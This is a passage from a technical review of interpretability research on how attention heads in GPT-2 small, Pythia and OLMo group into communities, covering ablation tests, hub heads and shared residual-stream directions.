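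Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, comes closer to Wang's experiment by testing communities with ablation. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any position and marked the head as focused if that weight was above the head's own median. A statistical model estimated how well each head's focus predicts every other head's after accounting for the remaining heads, and a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the strength of these relations. The search relied partly on known head types, which Xu used to choose the number of groups and the group to test.

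On repeated random tokens, the clearest group in OLMo 1B was five heads in layer 0, all self-attending. Their relations with one another were 5.8 times as strong as their relations with other heads. Zeroing them raised the loss by 1.85 nats, slightly more than zeroing all 16 heads in the layer. Zeroing random sets of heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 nats on average, but the increases varied widely. The model was right only 1% of the time before any ablation, so it had little copying ability to lose.

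On natural text, zeroing a group of ten heads in layers 0 and 1 of OLMo 1B cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while zeroing random sets of heads slightly improved the loss. However, the random sets could include heads from any layer, and heads in the first two layers may matter more regardless of their group.

Heads that are active together don't always improve the model's predictions. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP "experts", Xu found a group of 22 heads whose removal improved the predictions. Even in the ordinary models, random tokens and natural text produced different groups. Xu therefore treats a group as a hypothesis until ablation confirms it. Wang's communities come from the weights, so they don't change with the text, but they also need to be confirmed by ablation.

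### Where the hubs fall

A hub can hold a community together or blur the boundaries between several, depending on where its links go. Suppose a hub's links have a total weight of 60, and each of five communities has a fifth of the graph's total weight. The expected weight by chance is 12 to each community. If the hub's links match this, adding the hub to any community leaves Q unchanged, so its placement is arbitrary. If a weight of 40 goes to one community, adding the hub to that community raises Q by 28/1,051, or about 0.027, which is a large gain for a single head.

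One can measure how evenly a hub's links are spread across communities by squaring the share of its link weight that goes to each community, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. The result is 0 for a hub whose links all go to one community and 0.8 for a hub whose link weight is split equally among five.

L4H11 probably helps hold the induction community together, since it has especially strong key-channel coupling to all five induction heads. Louvain could even be grouping these heads mainly because they share this source. One could check by deleting L4H11 from the graph, running Louvain again and seeing whether the five heads stay in one community.

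Wang names eight members of the induction community (the five induction heads, L4H11, L9H6 and L9H9) but does not say which community L4H7 or any other identity head belongs to. Readers could easily look this up using the released code and weights. If L4H7 relays information from many heads to many others, its links might be spread over several communities, and how they are spread would then be more informative than its assigned community.

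The projection-kernel graph that Yamagiwa and colleagues drew is a poor basis for determining how the heads divide into communities, because it has so few edges that moving the cutoff slightly could change the division a lot.

Xu's five self-attending heads in OLMo 1B come closest to a community of identity heads. GPT-2 small also has five identity heads in layer 0, but they can't link to one another in Wang's graph because they are in the same layer. They could share a community only through links to the same later heads.

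### Shared directions as another explanation

A head might also look central without any special relation to the heads around it. If most heads read and write along a few common directions in the residual stream, a head that puts much of its weight on those directions will couple with almost all of those heads. For example, if a writing head and a reading head each have 10% of their squared weight on one common direction, that direction alone adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to C², about eight times the value expected by chance.

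Wang looked for such directions by adding up the couplings of all heads. For any unit direction v, the total squared coupling with the model's query, key, value and output matrices, together with its embedding, position and unembedding matrices, is vᵀSv, where

S = Σ_X XXᵀ / ‖X‖²

and ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. Dividing by it gives every matrix the same influence. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the matrices share most. From the top ten, Wang chose the two with the highest ratio of coupling to the position embedding over coupling to the token embedding, on the grounds that induction depends on position. Wang then removed both directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

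In GPT-2 small, this removed 92.3% of the copying gain, almost as much as freezing the 30-head community. The loss on the copied block rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while the loss on the first block barely changed. Removing two random directions reduced the gain by only 0.2%.

The side effects were larger than those of freezing the community. Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, compared with 0.51 for freezing, so the probability of the right token fell about fivefold on average (geometric mean). Using the two directions along which the model's activations vary most instead removed slightly less of the copying gain but added 7.0 nats. In the three Pythia models, Wang's method added between 8.1 and 9.7 nats. With that much damage, the models barely work as language models, so their loss of copying is weak evidence about induction in particular.

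In Pythia-160m, removing the two most widely shared directions reduced the gain by 46%, while removing the two chosen for position reduced it by 95.8%, so the result doesn't show that widely shared directions matter most for copying. Position alone doesn't explain the result either, since removing the two main directions of GPT-2 small's position embedding reduced the gain by only 31.3%.

The direction and community results may reflect the same mechanism. A previous-token head relies on positional information, so deleting that information could stop L4H11 and its substitutes from attending to the previous token. The induction heads would then have nothing to match. Wang deleted the directions for every component at once, so the experiment can't show which heads relied on them. Deleting them only from the queries and keys of the previous-token heads would test this explanation.

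When heads weight shared directions heavily, the composition score should rise much more than the projection kernel, which ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. One could remove Wang's two directions from every head's weights, recompute both scores and redraw the graphs. If L4H7 or L4H11 lost most of its edges, its apparent centrality would come from directions that much of the model uses. If it kept those edges, the two directions could not explain why it is a hub.
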